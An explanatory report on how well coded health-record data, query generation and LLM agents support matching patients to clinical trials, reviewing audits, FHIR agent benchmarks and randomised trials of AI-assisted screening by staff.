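In an audit at Columbia University in New York, *Preliminary Evaluation of Common Data Elements Coverage of Oncology Clinical Trials* (Anand and Natarajan, 2025) found a coded chemotherapy procedure for 6.5% of 79,405 patients in a breast cancer group, compared with 7.8% for prostate cancer and 12.3% for brain cancer. Many patients without a code won't have needed chemotherapy, and others may have had drug records instead. Nearly half of the breast cancer trials mentioned chemotherapy in their criteria, but a missing procedure code would be poor evidence that a patient had never had it.

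The software should answer "no" to whether Ruth has had chemotherapy only if the record says so explicitly, for example in an oncologist's note. If it doesn't, someone should ask her or her doctor.

### How many criteria coded fields can answer

The share of health-record data that is unstructured doesn't determine what share of eligibility criteria need notes, because one coded number can settle a criterion and a long letter may settle none. The figure often given for unstructured data in health records, 80%, comes from business data, according to *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (2025).

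In the Columbia audit, common blood tests were on record for 64% to 85% of patients in the three cancer groups. Karnofsky performance status, a score for how well a patient manages daily life, was on record for only 6% of the brain cancer group, although 21% of brain cancer trials mentioned it.

The audit probably understates what the database contains, because it counted only exact codes. Only 19% of the breast cancer group had the code "carcinoma of breast", presumably because many of the others had more specific codes. The software that read the criteria also made mistakes, such as finding Opitz-Frias syndrome, a rare congenital condition, in 574 breast cancer trials. The contrast between blood tests and performance status is more reliable than any single percentage.

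AMIA's *Completeness of Common Data Elements for Breast Cancer Clinical Trials*, a follow-up presented in May 2026, compared several databases and found that completeness differed between them. How often trials mentioned an item poorly predicted how completely hospitals recorded it.

Outside cancer, the pattern is similar. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling*, checked which criteria of five dementia trials were searchable in Mayo Clinic records. Each trial had between 23 and 158 screened patients:

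| Type of criterion | Patients with searchable information |
|---|---|
| Age and other demographics | 100% in all five trials |
| Excluded diagnoses | 67% to 100% |
| Family history | 38% in one trial, none in the others |
| Cognitive tests | None |
| Genetic tests | None |

These gaps are serious because cognitive tests are central to dementia research and one of the five trials chose participants partly by genotype. Some zeros, though, may only mean that a trial had no criterion of that kind.

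Existing data are rarely enough to check all of a trial's eligibility criteria. *Supplementing Single‐Arm Trials with External Control Arms* (2025) examined whether German records could supply comparison groups for 379 cancer trials. Health records could reproduce the important eligibility criteria of 35 trials (9.2%), and insurance claims those of four (1.1%). Linking all four data sources in the study would have raised the total to 70 (18.4%). Recruitment can work with less complete data, because staff can look up the missing facts.

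Higher figures sometimes measure what a system could store. *Reusing data from HL7 CDA-based shared EHR systems for clinical trial conduct* (2025) found that ELGA, Austria's shared record system, could hold about three quarters of a standard list of trial data items in structured form. Laboratory tests made up half of that list. Scores, surgery and medical history would mostly be free text. The result doesn't show how often Austrian doctors fill in the structured fields.

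The poorly coded facts are common in cancer criteria. In *A Natural Language Processing Framework for Structuring and Visualizing Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Xie, Parikh and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label groups of similar inclusion criteria from company-sponsored trials. Performance status was the largest group for lung cancer and the second largest for digestive cancers. Previous treatment was the largest group for breast cancer.

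### What mCODE adds for cancer

mCODE is a set of about 40 FHIR templates for cancer data. It began in 2018, when the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the research organisation MITRE brought together 20 experts to choose the most important items. They narrowed the list to data that records were likely to contain and doctors could reasonably collect. The current version, HL7's *minimal Common Oncology Data Elements (mCODE) Implementation Guide* (2025), covers several facts that ordinary coded records handle badly:

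| Fact | What mCODE provides | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Performance status | Templates for the ECOG and Karnofsky scores | The score, if the doctor wrote only "walks unaided" |
| Biomarkers | Templates for genetic variants and tumour markers | The coded result, if the laboratory sent a PDF |
| Disease progression | A dated judgement, such as stable or worsening | Whether the change meets the trial's definition |
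| Line of therapy | Records of individual drugs | Which drugs belonged to which line |

mCODE doesn't require a hospital to collect any of this. If a doctor assesses a patient's ECOG status, the hospital must use the template when it shares the score, but no rule in mCODE makes the doctor assess it. Even the template for the patient has only four required items out of more than 60.

Even when the fields are full, it can take more work to establish whether a patient's cancer has progressed in the way a trial requires. One of Ruth's trials required her cancer to have grown while she was taking osimertinib. She takes it as a tablet at home, so her record would contain an order for it but no administered doses. The software would look for a disease status of "worsening" dated between the start and end of her treatment. But HL7 defines disease status as a clinician's qualitative judgement, and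 a trial may require a measured increase in tumour size.

The reason for stopping a drug could help determine eligibility, but a reviewer warned in a comment to HL7 that doctors routinely record it for the whole treatment plan rather than for each drug. The reviewer wrote that requiring it for each drug would make it harder for hospitals on Epic, a widely used record system, to send mCODE data.

Counting lines of therapy takes a further step, because one line can include several drugs and a change of drug doesn't always start a new line. Onconova, a separate guide to cancer data in FHIR, adds a field that records whether a drug is the main treatment within a line. If staff filled in this field, the software would have less to infer.

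### OMOP and searches of a whole hospital

FHIR works well for fetching one patient's records. To search thousands of patients for one trial, researchers often use a copy of the hospital's data in the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) data model. OMOP has standard tables for data such as conditions, drugs, measurements and procedures, and gives each medical concept a numeric ID. It also stores which concepts are subtypes of others, so a search for cisplatin can include every cisplatin product.

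Researchers have been turning eligibility criteria into OMOP queries since at least 2019, when Criteria2Query appeared. Its third version, in 2024, used GPT-4. In *Combining human and machine intelligence for clinical trial eligibility querying* (Fang, Idnay and colleagues, 2022), ten research coordinators corrected the second version's output, making an average of 9.9 changes per trial. More than half of the changes were deletions, and some of the deleted items were impossible to query, such as a requirement about the patient's caregiver.

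### Errors in converting criteria into queries

The most detailed study of these errors used models that are now old. In *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to find the right OMOP concept for 357 medical terms. It found 48.5% of them, compared with 32.0% for Usagi, a tool that looks for similar wording. For example, Usagi matched "human immunodeficiency virus" to contact with the virus, while GPT-4 correctly chose infection. GPT-4 correctly matched 73% of drugs but only 38% of measurements, so it would probably have had more trouble with Ruth's kidney test than with cisplatin.

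Eight models then wrote 760 queries for 19 trials. About a third contained what the study counts as hallucinations. The most common kind was a real concept in the wrong domain, such as a diagnosis where a drug belonged, followed by placeholders that someone would have to fill in. Only about 8% of the classified errors were concept numbers that didn't exist. That share may be too high, because the checker used a dataset with about 27,000 of OMOP's more than two million concepts and could have flagged real concepts as nonexistent.

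The study reports that a small open model, Llama 3 8B, produced usable queries 75.8% of the time and GPT-4 45.3%. These figures don't match the paper's formula, which multiplies the share of attempts that produced a query by the share without hallucinations. The formula gives about 70% for Llama and 65% for GPT-4, so the small model's advantage is doubtful.

A query can run perfectly and still miss nearly everyone. Lee and colleagues ran four GPT-4 queries on the records of Asan Medical Center in Seoul and compared the patients found with those from expert-approved lists of concepts. The Jaccard index below is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either:

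| Criterion | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.81 |
| Uncontrolled hypertension | 0.18 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.03 |
| Pregnancy | 0 |

The query for type 2 diabetes found only patients who were on the reference list, so its index of 0.03 means that it found about 3% of the patients on that list. The researchers think the query left out subtypes of the disease. A hospital that checked only the patients the query found would see no mistakes.

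Newer models make related errors. *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) examined 60 queries by GPT-5-mini. Of the errors, 54% were in how the query defined the patient group, such as searching for keywords when the task specified diagnosis codes. In May 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* described errors that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 made when turning written disease definitions into queries. In one case, o3 accepted a single diagnosis of an autoimmune disease when the definition required repeated diagnoses. Stronger models were available by December 2026, but these results are a good reason to test a query on patients already known to qualify.

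### Trials published as free text

Trial data are no better organized than patient data. ClinicalTrials.gov has searchable fields for condition, age, sex, location and recruitment status, but sponsors write the detailed criteria as free text. Some projects convert these criteria into structured data by hand. *MatchMiner* (2022), an open-source platform for cancer trials, has its own format for criteria, though staff may need to enter the genetic and clinical details manually. *AD-CDO* (2025) manually links common concepts from more than 1,500 Alzheimer's trials to standard vocabularies, including OMOP's, but doesn't yet define how the concepts relate to one another.

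Even finding candidate trials can be difficult. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Kentucky prototype that runs the open model DeepSeek-R1 on the university's own computers. It extracts a diagnosis from the patient's record and uses it to search ClinicalTrials.gov. At first it found few trials because its search terms were too precise. For example, a search for "adenocarcinoma of the bronchus" could miss trials registered under "non-small cell lung cancer".

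The researchers had the model list synonyms and broader names, then searched for those too. This produced about ten times as many candidates, an average of 950 for each of 30 synthetic patients. The number ranged from nearly 800 for a patient with a rare salivary gland cancer to over 5,000 for one with Hodgkin lymphoma.

DeepSeek-R1 then judged 28,575 patient-trial pairs and labelled 88% of them "not eligible". It judged that 16 of the 30 patients could join at least one trial immediately. Leach and colleagues consider the high rejection rate clinically plausible, but a system that wrongly rejected suitable trials would also have a high rate. No experts had checked the judgements, so the prototype's accuracy is unknown. The synonym search is its more useful result, but it adds hundreds of model judgements per patient.

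### Coded data, notes or both

The Kentucky prototype doesn't need FHIR. It extracts 14 kinds of information from free text, tables and PDF-like documents. This is attractive for hospitals with poor coded data. It also suits facts such as performance status and treatment history, which staff often write down but don't code. In *The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some*, a 2024 interview study, staff who screen cancer patients described records as mainly unstructured apart from demographics and diagnosis and procedure codes.

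Coded data are faster and cheaper to search, and the same query gives the same answer every time. Yang and colleagues' system, which queries coded data at Zhongshan Hospital, was 88% accurate when experts reviewed its matches. But Yang and colleagues say it would need further work on matching terms before it could serve many hospitals.

FHIR and OMOP reduce that work for the people who write queries but shift much of it to the people who prepare the data. In *EHR2Trace* (2026), a project to convert hospital records into standard formats, an automatic matcher linked 129 of 139 free-text drug names to RxNorm, and a reviewer agreed with 93.8% of those links (about 121). The other 18 names, 13% of the total, had no link or a disputed one. If one of them were a local name for carboplatin, a query for platinum drugs would miss every patient recorded under that name.

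Software that reads notes avoids most of this mapping, but a system that works on one hospital's notes may do worse on another's because hospitals differ in their abbreviations, templates and languages. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) lists weak local validation among the recurring risks of using AI to run trials. Hospitals need to test either design on local patients before staff rely on it.

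Combining coded data with clinical notes is probably the best choice for most hospitals. In 2026, Cleveland Clinic's *AI can unlock EHR data to determine trial eligibility* reported 96% accuracy for a system that used both to check nine types of criteria. Filtering on coded data first can save money. At the $0.96 per patient-trial pair reported from Memorial Sloan Kettering, having a language model read the notes of 10,000 patients for one trial would cost $9,600. If age and diagnosis codes cut the list to 500, the cost would fall to $480. But a filter as incomplete as the type 2 diabetes query in Seoul would discard 97% of the patients it should keep before the model read any notes.

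## Tests of agents that query FHIR records

An agent can try another search when the first finds nothing, so in principle it can recover from a query with the wrong code. Three benchmarks published between September 2025 and November 2026 test how well agents search FHIR records and interpret what they find.

None of the three benchmarks tests trial matching. The agents answer questions about patients or carry out a doctor's tasks. Applying the results to matching is a reasonable inference because a matching agent needs the same kinds of record, but the benchmarks can't show how often an error would change an eligibility verdict.

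### Finding the records and still getting the answer wrong

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions that originally came from healthcare professionals. Each question concerns one patient in a FHIR version of MIMIC-IV, a public set of anonymised hospital records. One example is when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 that day. About 24% of the questions have no matching data in the patient's file.

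The average patient has about 9,000 FHIR records. These total roughly 3 million tokens (word fragments), too many for the models to read at once, but 80% of the questions need no more than two records.

The agents searched in one of two ways. Some wrote their own FHIR queries. Others used a retriever, a ready-made tool that fetches every record of a chosen type for the patient. Some could search repeatedly, and some could write and run Python code to process the results. These are the scores for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025:

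| Agent design | Needed records found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One search, own query | 43% | 25% |
| One search, retriever | 58% | 22% |
| One search, retriever and code | 58% | 33% |
| Repeated searches, retriever | 71% | 20% |
| Repeated searches, retriever and code | 68% | 50% |

Agents that searched repeatedly found more of the needed records, but they gave more correct answers only when they could also write code. The retriever returned much irrelevant material, and even agents that had found everything they needed did better when it returned less of this material. Medication questions were especially hard. Without both code and repeated searches, o4-mini answered at most 10% of them correctly, which is worrying for trials that depend on treatment history.

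Three other models scored 44% to 47% with the best design. All four are now old, and the researchers let them read only 32,000 tokens at a time, so current agents should do better. The kinds of failure are probably more informative than the scores:

| Failure | What happened in the test | Invented matching error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record type | The agent looked for ostomy output among procedures and counted 0 entries. The 68 entries were stored as observations. | It looks for Ruth's performance status among her diagnoses and finds no score. | Eligible patient rejected |
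| Wrong code | It used the standard code for respiratory rate, but the data had a local code. | It finds no platelet count, which the trial requires. | Eligible patient rejected |
| Medication link not followed | It missed a famotidine prescription because the drug's name was in a separate, linked record. | It misses carboplatin in a trial that excludes earlier platinum treatment. | Ineligible patient accepted |
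| Filtering on display text instead of codes | It missed laboratory results or picked the wrong ones. | It finds an old result labelled "creatinine" but not a newer, worse one labelled "creat, serum". | Ineligible patient accepted |
| Faulty generated code | It retrieved the right data, then wrote code with syntax or logic errors. | Its code picks the highest neutrophil count instead of the latest. | Ineligible patient accepted |

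The first two matching errors lead to rejection only if the system counts missing facts against the patient.

### Changing the evidence but not the question

An agent that answers "not found" may be right only because its search failed. *PatientFlowSynth*, from researchers at Oracle, can detect this because it asks the same question about several versions of one patient's chart. For example, the question might be whether she received a vaccine at her last completed visit:

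| Vaccine record in the chart | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Marked "completed" | Supported |
| Marked "not-done" | Refuted |
| No usable record | Insufficient evidence |
| One "completed" and one "not-done" | Conflicting evidence |

The patient, the question and the retrieval program are the same in all four versions. The retrieval program is a hidden series of searches and rules that produces the right answer, which the researchers checked by running it on every chart. Any difference between an agent's results on two versions must therefore come from the evidence or from chance variation in the model.

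The researchers began with 225 synthetic patients and made 32 versions of each chart by varying the evidence for two claims and adding or leaving out a distracting record. With 18 question templates, this produced 80 tasks per patient, or 18,000 in total. For strict success on a task, the agent must give the right labels, cite records that exactly match an accepted set and, where the task needs one, carry out a complete search.

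The main experiment tested whether explaining a FHIR status term would improve a model's performance. FHIR calls a visit an "encounter" and marks it "finished" when it is over. "Completed" is a valid status for a vaccine but not for an encounter. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, attempted 3,600 tasks that mentioned a "completed" visit, both with and without a note that FHIR records this status as "finished". To balance the design, half the patients had the version with the note first and half had it second. The note raised strict success from 40.7% to 51.3%.

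On the 900 tasks where the main claim lacked sufficient evidence, however, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% without the note to 29.3% with it. Without the note, Luna failed to find the visit in 239 of these tasks but still gave the right label in 235 of those 239. When it did find the visit, it was right only 31% of the time. With the note, it found every visit, so the lower score mostly reflects the loss of labels that Luna had got right by luck without finding the visit.

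A matching agent could be right by the same kind of luck. If Ruth's chart lists interstitial lung disease as "unconfirmed", an agent that never finds the entry will leave her on the list. An agent that searches better might find the entry, treat it as a diagnosis and wrongly exclude her. Luna made this kind of mistake in 91 of the 226 labels that went from right to wrong with the note, accepting a diagnosis that the evidence didn't establish. Misreading a "not-done" vaccine as given would instead make an ineligible patient look eligible for a trial that requires the vaccine.

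The note's benefit varied greatly between models. In a repeat with 48 new patients, GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 35.9% to 80.4%. In separate tests, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 64.1% to 65.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 18.2% to 14.6%, and both changes could be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B had little room to improve at finding the visit, which it already did in over 99% of tasks. Its strict success rate was still about 10%.

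Strict scoring also rejects some sound searches. When the researchers accepted equivalent searches, Luna's gain from the note grew from 10.6 to 17.7 points. Under the strict score, Luna succeeded on only 13% of tasks that needed three linked searches, such as from a visit to a diagnostic report to a result, even with the note and only one claim to check.

### The check on MIMIC records

The Oracle researchers also tested Luna and Terra on edited charts from 74 real patients in MIMIC-IV. This time every prompt listed the search and citation requirements, and half also explained how to interpret each status value. Those explanations raised strict success from 62.7% to 97.1% for Luna and from 62.5% to 99.2% for Terra. On the 148 tasks with insufficient evidence, Luna labelled one correctly without the explanations and Terra none, but both labelled all 148 correctly with them.

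This is strong evidence that the two models can apply a complete set of status rules. It's weaker evidence that they can search records, because the agents didn't have to find a visit first. The test covered only laboratory results and procedures. The researchers left out diagnoses because the MIMIC records lacked the verification status that the rules require. A hospital whose diagnoses lack this field couldn't use such a rule to separate confirmed from suspected diagnoses either.

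### Longer tasks in PhysicianBench

Agents now handle most single FHIR steps well. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 mostly one-step tasks such as fetching a laboratory value or placing an order. Tasks involving thresholds and time windows have been harder. In *ART* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every simple lookup but only 32% and 38% of tasks involving a threshold or condition. Both models date from 2024 and are very old, but trial criteria contain many such conditions.

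*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much longer tasks, adapted from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. An agent must find the relevant data and notes, interpret them, place orders and write a plan, which takes 27 tool calls on average. It completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in that task, and there are 670 checkpoints across all tasks.

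| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% |

Across all 12 models tested, clinical reasoning accounted for about 50% of failed checkpoints, placing orders for 19%, documentation for 18% and data retrieval for 12%. These shares depend partly on the number of checkpoints of each kind, so they don't prove that reasoning was the models' weakest skill.

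Opus 4.6's mistakes show how such failures could affect matching. The model described one patient as not taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although pantoprazole was in the chart. If a trial excluded such drugs, this ineligible patient would look eligible. In another case, it mistook secondary adrenal insufficiency, which starts outside the adrenal glands, for the primary form, which starts in them. That patient would seem to qualify for a trial of the primary form and be wrongly excluded from a trial of the secondary form.

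In the same case, the agent wrote that the patient needed an urgent cardiology referral but never created the order. A matching agent might similarly note that Ruth needs a new brain scan but fail to request it, leaving an eligible patient's status undecided until the trial closes. Many documentation failures were earlier errors repeated in the final text. If an agent misread the date of an old heart scan and wrote it up as current, a reviewer might accept a patient whose heart function no longer qualified.

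In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) reran the 100 tasks with eight models. GPT-5.5 again came first, with 38%, or 45% with added software that checked evidence and actions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17%, or 22% with the software. Tang and Wang describe these figures as the chance of at least one success in three attempts. Liu and colleagues had reported 57% for GPT-5.5 on that measure. But all the new scores on these tasks are whole percentages, which the stated formula would rarely produce, so they may be success rates for a single attempt. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the intermediate steps, so many of its failed tasks were partly right.

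*HealthAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on a broader set of healthcare tasks, including tasks with medical images. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, succeeded 57.3% of the time. All these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

### The missing comparison with clinical notes

There seems to be no published comparison of one matching agent run on the same patients with coded FHIR fields, with notes, and with both. Such a comparison would help a hospital decide what data to give an agent. The useful contrast is between coded fields and text, because FHIR can also carry notes as attached documents.

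Most of the matching systems that Morrison and colleagues reviewed received free text. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* cites a 2023 system that turned criteria into record queries and had a patient-level recall of 67% to 77%. Comparing that recall with a result from notes would give little evidence about the effect of the data source, because the patients, trials and models also differ. PhysicianBench comes closer to measuring that effect because its agents can read both notes and coded fields, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the agents with either one removed.

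Matching patients using coded fields alone would probably work poorly for many cancer trials. *Piloting an automated clinical trial eligibility surveillance and provider alert system* cites an experiment on breast cancer trials in which 96% of the eligibility information appeared only in free text.

### Rules for status fields

Of the possible remedies, complete status rules have the best evidence, which comes from the MIMIC test. Incomplete rules can increase errors. In another *PatientFlowSynth* experiment, a note listed the statuses that allow a usable test result but left out the requirement that the result also contain a value. With this note, Luna wrongly accepted 15 of 32 claims that lacked evidence, compared with 3 of 32 with an irrelevant note of the same length.

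Putting a missing-data policy in the prompt barely helped in the VERDICT study. The MIMIC scores were near-perfect, but the MIMIC rules were much simpler, since each one linked a few status values to an answer. Ordinary software can apply such rules before a language model sees the records, which is probably safer than relying on a prompt.

Clinicians should approve the rules first. Two reviewers independently labelled 24 charts and agreed on 22, but an earlier reviewer raised concerns about 11 of 20 cases, often because the display didn't clearly show what had happened.

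### Fixed queries and code checks

Fixed query tools can prevent some search errors. With a single search, o4-mini found 58% of the needed records using the retriever, compared with 43% using its own queries. However, it didn't answer more questions correctly with the retriever.

*PRomop* (2026) describes a more rigid design, which converts FHIR and other data once into a table with 304 columns. A matching tool then checks each criterion against the table and labels the trial "eligible", "potential" or "ineligible". Because every search uses the same table, programmers can make sure once that the conversion follows medication links, but any mistake in the conversion affects every search. Criteria about facts that have no column in the table need another source. The paper doesn't evaluate the matching tool in detail, so it provides little evidence of how well the design works for trial matching.

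Checking medical codes is especially important for searches, because a search with the wrong code may return nothing, as happened with the respiratory rate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the FHIR server rejected some orders because they had wrong codes or missing fields, which at least showed that something was wrong. Before accepting an empty search result, software could check whether the code occurs anywhere in the hospital's data and, if it doesn't, try known local codes. This should take little computation, but none of the three main benchmarks measured how much it would help.

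Some evidence suggests that agents can learn to avoid the wrong record type. In *FHIR-AgentEval*, Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long-term memory built during training. The memory reduced confusion between record types, and the best version improved success on new tasks by 9.1%. The tasks involved appointments and genetic testing, so the benefit for matching patients to trials is uncertain.

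Programs that an agent writes need a different check. A syntax error usually stops the program, but code that picks the highest neutrophil count instead of the latest will run normally. Hospitals could replace agent-written code with tested functions for common tasks, such as finding the latest result before a given date.

Searches can also fail for technical reasons. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) introduced faults into searches for 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS answered 133 of 500 faulty cases correctly with no extra help, 175 with added instructions and 187 with a protective program called MedGuard. The difference between added instructions and MedGuard could be due to chance, so a hospital might try adding instructions first. Two of the four models tested gained little or nothing from MedGuard.

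### Links to source records

Links let staff open the record behind each judgement, and the MIMIC test shows why they need to read it. Without the status rules, Luna cited exactly the right records in 589 of 592 tasks but gave the right answer in only 371. Checking only that the citations were relevant would have missed nearly all of these errors, but a reviewer could have caught many of them by reading the cited records and knowing what the status values meant.

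A link to a record can't show that no other record exists. To support "no earlier platinum treatment", the system should also list the record types, codes and dates it searched, and confirm that it received every page of results. In practice, results can be incomplete. Liu and colleagues' software cut off any tool response after 10,000 characters. It warned the agent when this happened, but an agent that ignored the warning could miss a carboplatin order that came after the cutoff.

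Hospitals need to test the model together with the software around it. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested five models with five software set-ups and found that the set-up, including how well it suited the model, explained about a quarter of the variation in results. No set-up was best for every model and task.

Matched charts would make a good test. Staff could invent a patient who qualifies for a trial that excludes earlier platinum treatment, and whose chart has a cisplatin dose marked "not-done". Changing that status to "completed" should change the system's verdict from eligible to ineligible. If staff delete the dose record instead, the system should ask for confirmation, unless another source establishes that the patient never had the drug.

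## Randomised and crossover comparisons of staff with and without AI

Staff who use matching software may correct its mistakes or copy them, and they may save time or spend it on checking. Tests of the software alone can't measure these effects, so researchers have staff do the same work with and without AI, on sets of patients or charts that are as alike as possible. Three experiments published between February 2025 and September 2026 did this. Two found that AI made the work much faster, and the third found almost no difference in time.

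### Faster recruitment for a heart-failure trial

RECTIFIER is a screening tool built at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Its developers first used it for COPILOT-HF, a trial of two ways to improve heart-failure patients' prescriptions through remote care. Coded data can reliably settle ten of the trial's 23 eligibility criteria, according to *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024). RECTIFIER assesses the other 13 from clinical notes. One is whether the patient has symptomatic heart failure, and the other 12 are exclusion criteria.

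The average patient had 120 notes from the previous two years. RECTIFIER splits them into overlapping passages of up to 1,000 tokens. A separate model converts each passage and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software picks the three passages closest in meaning to the question. GPT-4 reads those three and answers yes or no. Shorter passages often left out crucial information. In one case, the software wrongly concluded that a patient was still taking ambrisentan, a drug for pulmonary hypertension.

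In a test on past records, an expert clinician supplied the reference answers for 1,509 patients. RECTIFIER's sensitivity was 92.3% and its specificity 93.9%, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for the study staff who had originally screened the patients. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) gives the cost as about $0.11 per patient.

The randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in February 2025, tested the tool on live recruitment. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, describes a database query that selected patients with a heart-failure diagnosis and a recent measurement of heart function, and excluded those already taking the recommended drugs at adequate doses. The researchers then randomised 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening.

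In the manual group, staff read the charts themselves. In the AI group, RECTIFIER assessed the charts, and staff briefly checked only the patients it had judged eligible, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Patient navigators then phoned the eligible patients in both groups without knowing which group each patient was in.

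| Result | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The main outcome was the time taken to determine that a patient was eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports a hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning roughly that eligible patients were identified in the AI group at 1.78 times the manual rate throughout the study. The hazard ratio for enrolment was 1.79.

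The gap between 20.4% and 12.7% most likely arose because staff with AI got much further through their list in the same fixed screening period, rather than because of a difference in accuracy. Randomisation should have put about the same share of truly eligible patients in both groups. If the staff had finished every chart, the small difference in sensitivity in the earlier test (92.3% against 90.1%) could not explain why the group with AI found 61% more eligible patients.

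Alternatively, the brief check may have let through patients who didn't qualify, though the enrolment figures are some evidence against this. Of the patients found eligible, 7.6% enrolled in the AI group and 6.7% in the manual group, so the extra patients were about as likely to enrol as the others.

The enrolment result is less certain, because only 54 people enrolled. A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range for the ratio of just over 1 to about 3. Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to complete enrolment. That would require the faster rate to last throughout recruitment. If a hospital has a limited number of suitable patients, a manual team might eventually reach the same people, and the benefit of AI would be reaching them sooner.

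The researchers also compared the race, gender and ethnicity of the patients enrolled through each method and found no significant differences. With so few people enrolled, only a very large difference would have shown up.

Unlu and the two senior authors, Samuel Aronson and Alexander Blood, disclosed that they had recently acquired equity in the company AIwithCare. The Accelerator for Clinical Transformation, a unit of the hospital group in which Aronson and Blood hold senior posts, paid for the study. Randomisation and the navigators' blinding limit how much these interests could have affected enrolment. Eligibility was easier to influence because the staff who checked RECTIFIER's output knew they were in the AI group.

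### Better cancer data in the same time

Parikh, Kolla and colleagues (2026, *Nature Communications*) ran a randomised trial on the charts of 355 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer or colorectal cancer. Research coordinators reviewed the charts either alone or with software from Mendel.ai that combines a language model with logical rules.

The coordinators extracted facts commonly needed to check eligibility for cancer trials, such as stage and biomarkers, but didn't judge whether a patient could join a particular trial. *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, an interim report from 2024, reports that the software covered 13 common criteria. Syfrah (2024), a website that reproduces registry entries, gives the scoring rules. Two or three clinicians, who didn't know how the coordinators had reviewed each chart, agreed on the right answers. A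 coordinator's answer counted as correct only if it matched theirs exactly. The main outcome was the percentage of correct answers per chart, averaged over all charts.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per chart | 76.5% | 71.1% |
| Average time per chart | 37.4 minutes | 37.8 minutes |

The trial was designed to show that review with AI was not appreciably worse than review without it, and review with AI turned out to be better. The gain of 5.4 percentage points is modest. If each chart had 13 items, it would mean about two more correct answers for every three charts. Each of those answers might or might not change whether a patient qualifies for a trial, so the result can't be converted directly into a number of eligible patients found.

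In Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, Ravi Parikh estimates that the improvement could let a busy cancer centre screen 10 to 20 more patients each week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. These figures are projections, because the study's coordinators worked on old, anonymised charts and did not offer any patient a trial.

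The same article reports that the software alone was less accurate than the coordinators alone. Coordinators using the software were therefore more accurate than either alone, so the software was useful as an aid to staff, though it could not have replaced them.

The final figures show a difference of only 24 seconds per chart between staff with and without AI, although earlier reports from the project had indicated a time saving. Parikh attributes the lack of a saving to coordinators spending less time finding information and more time checking what the software had found. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), a paper on the economics of these tools, still cites one of the earlier reports, led by one of Parikh's co-authors, as evidence that working with AI substantially reduces processing time.

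Mendel.ai paid for the study but, according to Winship Cancer Institute, had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. However, patients could be included only if they had at least five documents in Mendel's own database, and Clinical Trials Arena, reporting the interim results in 2024, said Mendel had conducted the trial in collaboration with the University of Pennsylvania. An American Society of Clinical Oncology disclosure page lists an ownership interest in Mendel for Parikh, as well as consulting work and research funding. The blinded reference answers are a safeguard against biased scoring, but they don't show whether the software would do as well on charts from outside the company's database.

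### Automation bias and its opposite

AI improved accuracy on average, but its effect varied widely between criteria. It helped most with biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment. Parikh's post about the results, *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, gives accuracy on biomarkers as 91% with AI and 81% without. Coordinators were less accurate with AI than without it on ECOG performance status, a score of daily functioning.

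Where the software was badly wrong, the coordinators who used it did worse than those who worked alone. Parikh attributes this kind of harm to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. This could plausibly happen with performance status, because software may have to infer the score from a doctor's description, and an inferred "1" looks the same on the screen as one copied from a note.

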